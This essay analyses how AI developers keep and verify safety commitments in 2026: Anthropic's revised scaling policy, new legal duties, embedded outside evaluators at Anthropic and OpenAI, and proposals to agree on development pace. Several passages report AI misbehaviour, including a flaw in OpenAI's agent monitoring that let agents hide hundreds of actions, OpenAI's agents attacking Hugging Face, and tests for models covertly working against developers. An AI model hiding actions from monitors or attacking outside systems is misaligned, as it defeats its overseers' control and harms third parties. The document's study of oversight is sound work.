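Mowshowitz also mentions a test from the researcher Peter Wildeford, who says that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends for the industry even when it is ahead. This is a fair standard for the company because the appendix promises a strong safety argument when Anthropic is ahead.

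Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They see three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, at the risk of falling behind. It could leave the promise in place and then use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment that the company would not honour in practice.

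The old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because it might then have to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. Under the new policy, it can report a high risk and continue. That should make its reports more honest, but it also makes a high risk easier to accept.

I think the reply is right about honesty, but a useful signal has been lost. Williams and Freund themselves note that a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. A pause is costly, like the effort that persuades followers in Hermalin's model. A Risk Report is closer to an announcement, which persuades followers only if they think the leader is honest. By relying more on reports, Anthropic made its leadership depend more on its honesty just when some people had begun to doubt its word.

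Outside reviewers can make up for some of this, since rivals who distrust Anthropic may still trust METR. When Williams and Freund wrote, the policy required outside review only under narrow conditions, and they complained that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

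Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic sees a collective-action problem, in which no developer can realistically adopt the strongest safeguards alone, it should do more to persuade governments to require them of every developer.

### From promises to legal duties

Governments have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which makes part of the norm compulsory. The requirements come from the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

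New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the European Commission can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could save $100 million by neglecting a duty under both laws. New York's fine would not deter it. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, which should deter it if the chance of having to pay is above about 7%.

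Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by writing a second document. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May 2026, and explained that some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. The legal documents provide a minimum that does not depend on anyone's reputation, though everything above that minimum is still voluntary.

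The minimum may also be quite low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes an objection from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal purposes, and that this framework has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. OpenAI then produced a separate document too. It may have copied Anthropic, which would show that developers can follow a leader towards weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. But both companies faced the same laws and could have reached the same solution independently.

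California's law took effect the month before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a large rival could not legally respond by withdrawing its framework, even if it had lost all faith in Anthropic. The survival of the frameworks since then is therefore weak evidence that developers still believe in the norm. Better evidence would come from the parts that the law doesn't require, such as whether OpenAI keeps, tightens or uses its competitor clause when it finishes revising its framework.

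## Shared evaluation of AI models and its renewal among rivals

Rivals can read a developer's safety framework but usually can't see whether the developer follows it. An outside evaluator can check and report back. Developers began to admit government testers in 2024, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. In the autumn of 2026 they started to admit embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access much like an employee's. The newest arrangements are weeks or months old, so the older ones are better evidence of whether shared evaluation lasts.

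### Earlier rounds of testing

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but that September both companies said they were still working with it and the British institute. The testing lasted at least a year and continued after a change of government. Each company had its own agreement with a government that would notice if it withdrew, so neither had to rely on the other's example.

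In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, without a third party. OpenAI published its results on 27 August. It tested whether Claude models prioritised the right instructions, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, made things up or schemed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports.

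Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. The companies published their findings anyway, so this kind of cooperation does not require rivals to be on good terms. But the exercise was also easy to agree to, because each company tested products that the other already sold and learned nothing about how the other trained its models or used them internally. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether the companies ran a second round.

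METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has a longer record of repeat work at Anthropic. METR (2025) reviewed the company's pilot risk report, and much of the evidence behind that report was already public. METR (2026) then reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for the company and little benefit for the public. METR's next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen of its questions. METR's review of the August report followed in November.

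So the reviews continued after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the public gradually saw a smaller share of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had seen much more than before, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, so the public may still have learned more in total. Judging whether an arrangement has been renewed therefore requires looking at its terms as well as whether it continues.

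### From one company's pledge to two programmes

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before Anthropic promised it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the problems that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. They could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

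Researchers from the nonprofits also investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to make other developers match it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)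 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would follow.

The US government then brought in more companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

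Anthropic was the first to carry out its pledge. It had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and on 15 October it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

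Google, Meta and xAI have done less in public. All three signed the accord and so promised to use some kind of outside evaluator. METR also works with Google and Meta, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* mentions. Google DeepMind and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But none of the three seems to have announced embedded evaluators by early December, so only one rival has clearly followed Anthropic, and on weaker terms.

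### What the evaluators may see and publish

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the positions of two of OpenAI's assessors. The details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

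| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and periods, and employees whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
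| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | A report under Transluce's editorial control, but with no results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only, and METR can object in public | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, but Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |

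METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It may later assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Anthropic also treats some evaluators differently from METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in that tier for now. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the talks.

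Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

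Transluce's published terms include no rule for ending its pilot early. In practice, any developer could probably end such an arrangement by closing its offices and systems to the evaluators. This would be a visible act for a company that has promised ongoing access, whereas one that has agreed to six weeks can let the time run out without breaking a promise.

### Trusting the evaluator instead of the leader

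Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader is really keeping an expensive safeguard. The rival needs to be 69% confident to keep its own, as in the two-firm game with a discount factor of 0.55. Now an evaluator inspects the leader. It never raises a false alarm, and it would catch a breach 80% of the time. If it reports no breach, the rival's confidence rises to

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%,

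and the rival keeps its safeguard. But if the evaluator has such narrow access that it would catch a breach only 20% of the time, a clean report raises the rival's confidence to just 65%, which is not enough. With these numbers, the evaluator has to be able to catch at least one breach in three.

The rival needs a good opinion of the evaluator, though not of the leader's character. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that the evaluator would approve anything, even a well-informed clean report raises its confidence only to 79%. This is partly why it matters who pays the evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, and Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself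 thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company it evaluates for future access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but OpenAI will decide whether it can. I don't know of any evidence that this dependence has softened a report, and METR's criticisms of both companies suggest that it didn't soften METR's. But evaluators would have less incentive to be lenient if someone other than the company chose them. The Decoder describes a proposal from Anthropic for a system of ratings and assignments that would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

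Rivals who cooperate conditionally most need to know whether the others are keeping their commitments. Amodei's proposal would have evaluators check this, but Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments does. Apollo might establish that OpenAI's models do not secretly work against the company, which would be valuable, but Anthropic would still not know whether OpenAI had followed its own rules about when to delay a release.

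Rivals are also the people the host most wants to hide evidence from. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry seems reasonable, but it means rivals get METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

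An evaluator that works for several rivals could compare them, but it could also leak their secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI are meeting the same standard. To solve this, the two companies could agree on a short list of facts that every evaluator may publish, such as whether the host company followed its own release procedure.

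These arrangements still depend on the host's goodwill. OpenAI approves the people whom Transluce sends, decides whether they get more access, and can ask them to redact their report. Transluce has some protection because its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders should at least find out if OpenAI becomes less cooperative.

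Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and nuclear inspectors are backed by insurers and a federal regulator, but METR can do little to a developer that ignores its findings except publish them.

Contracts also cannot guarantee that safety tests are informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the verification and auditing that people discuss. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to tell whether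 the results mean much. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly doubts that we can learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

### Attempts to agree on pace

Evaluation is meant to let rivals verify one another's promises. They may then be able to agree on how fast to build more powerful models, which is a harder kind of cooperation. Amodei's second step is for developers in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. His third is for governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate.

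So far the developers have mostly agreed to keep talking. In the accord, the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Such meetings could help, as Keohane argues they do for governments, but the signatories still have to work out most of the content of those standards and practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

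On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. Different groups of developers have therefore agreed to different things, and only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly central to all the agreements.

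On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

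A shared number would make it easier to agree on what counts as defection. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects developers to turn to more reinforcement learning if perplexity is limited. Suppose developers agreed not to go below a perplexity of 4. One of them could stop there and use reinforcement learning to raise its model's success rate on difficult tasks from 40% to 70%. Its rivals would probably feel cheated, even though it had technically kept the agreement.

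This exchange is still encouraging. OpenAI proposed the measure, and Anthropic, usually described as the leader on safety, responded. OpenAI has also released perplexity figures, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. The role of proposing the next step can apparently move from one rival to another. However, publishing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model, and neither company has yet agreed to a binding limit.

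### Penalties, incumbents and antitrust

The accord creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in a summary of the accord's terms. If a signatory never appoints an outside evaluator, or chooses a very lenient one, the other five have no agreed way to punish it.

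Existing law can punish companies for some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that independent experts had checked its safeguards when nobody had, the FTC could bring a case. This gives developers a reason to keep specific promises, but also to make vague ones. For example, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise of "employee-like access", because nobody has defined the term. The FTC may also be unwilling to act under a president who prefers that companies police themselves.

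States may be more willing. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law will then have to admit an auditor whatever they think of Anthropic, though they may not have to give that auditor access comparable to METR's.

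Others object that strict rules favour the companies that propose them. When Amodei called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The worry has some basis. If hosting evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's answer is to apply the rules only to developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. That spares most small companies, but a new competitor would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders.

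The objection also applies to agreements on pace. If every developer slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead over China, and argues that coordination would let developers slow down without giving up commercial advantage. A developer in third place may see this as a reason to refuse. The others could offer it something in return, such as access to their safety research, but such a deal would bring the rivals closer together and worry competition lawyers more.

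Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to agreements on the pace of development than to shared evaluation. Competitors that agree to delay better products act much like a cartel limiting output, and good motives are not a reliable defence. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. They can both be right, because a company can decide alone to slow down or admit evaluators, and the legal risk begins when its decision depends on an agreement with rivals.

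This makes it awkward for developers to make commitments that depend on what their competitors do. A promise such as "We will delay if you do" is what the theory recommends, but a competition authority would find it suspicious. Even an allegation can do a lot of damage, as it did to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Developers can reduce the risk by making separate promises in public and by dealing with evaluators rather than with one another. An evaluator could still cause trouble if it passed confidential plans between developers, as Informed Sources passed prices between the petrol chains in Melbourne. The separation inside METR may therefore have a legal use as well as a commercial one.

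Governments could remove much of this risk by requiring the same conduct from everyone. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. If Congress passed such a law, developers would no longer need to agree among themselves, but as of early December Congress had not passed one.

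### Reading the first months

OpenAI announced its programme 65 days after Amodei's pledge and Altman's reply. The timing is consistent with OpenAI following Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had already run an embedded pilot in July and August, its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had signed the White House Accord. When OpenAI announced the four assessors, it linked them to its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge.

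I think Anthropic mainly contributed by setting a standard. Before September, OpenAI could have described six weeks of limited access as a generous experiment, but afterwards critics compared it with "employee-like access" and found it lacking. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements when Altman had already promised much more. OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other researchers, who also see the programme as a retreat, so they may not be neutral. But their complaint is based on a promise that Altman made in response to Anthropic's.

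None of this shows that the practice will last. A pilot requires little of a developer, so one that means to continue and one that only wants good publicity will both probably start one. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, and that the first would certainly run a pilot while the second would do so 90% of the time. Seeing a pilot would then raise our confidence that the developer means to continue from 50% to only 53%. If a developer that means to continue would renew with broader access 80% of the time, and one that wants publicity 20%, seeing such a renewal would raise our confidence from 53% to about 82%.

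The first chance to see a renewal should come around the middle of January 2027, when Transluce's pilot is due to end. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment lasting about eight weeks. If OpenAI grants the broader access, that will be good evidence that it values the arrangement, but not that it doesn't need Anthropic's example, because Anthropic will probably still be hosting METR. We would learn more about whether OpenAI needs that example if, shortly before it had to decide, Anthropic restricted METR's access or METR publicly accused Anthropic of hiding too much.
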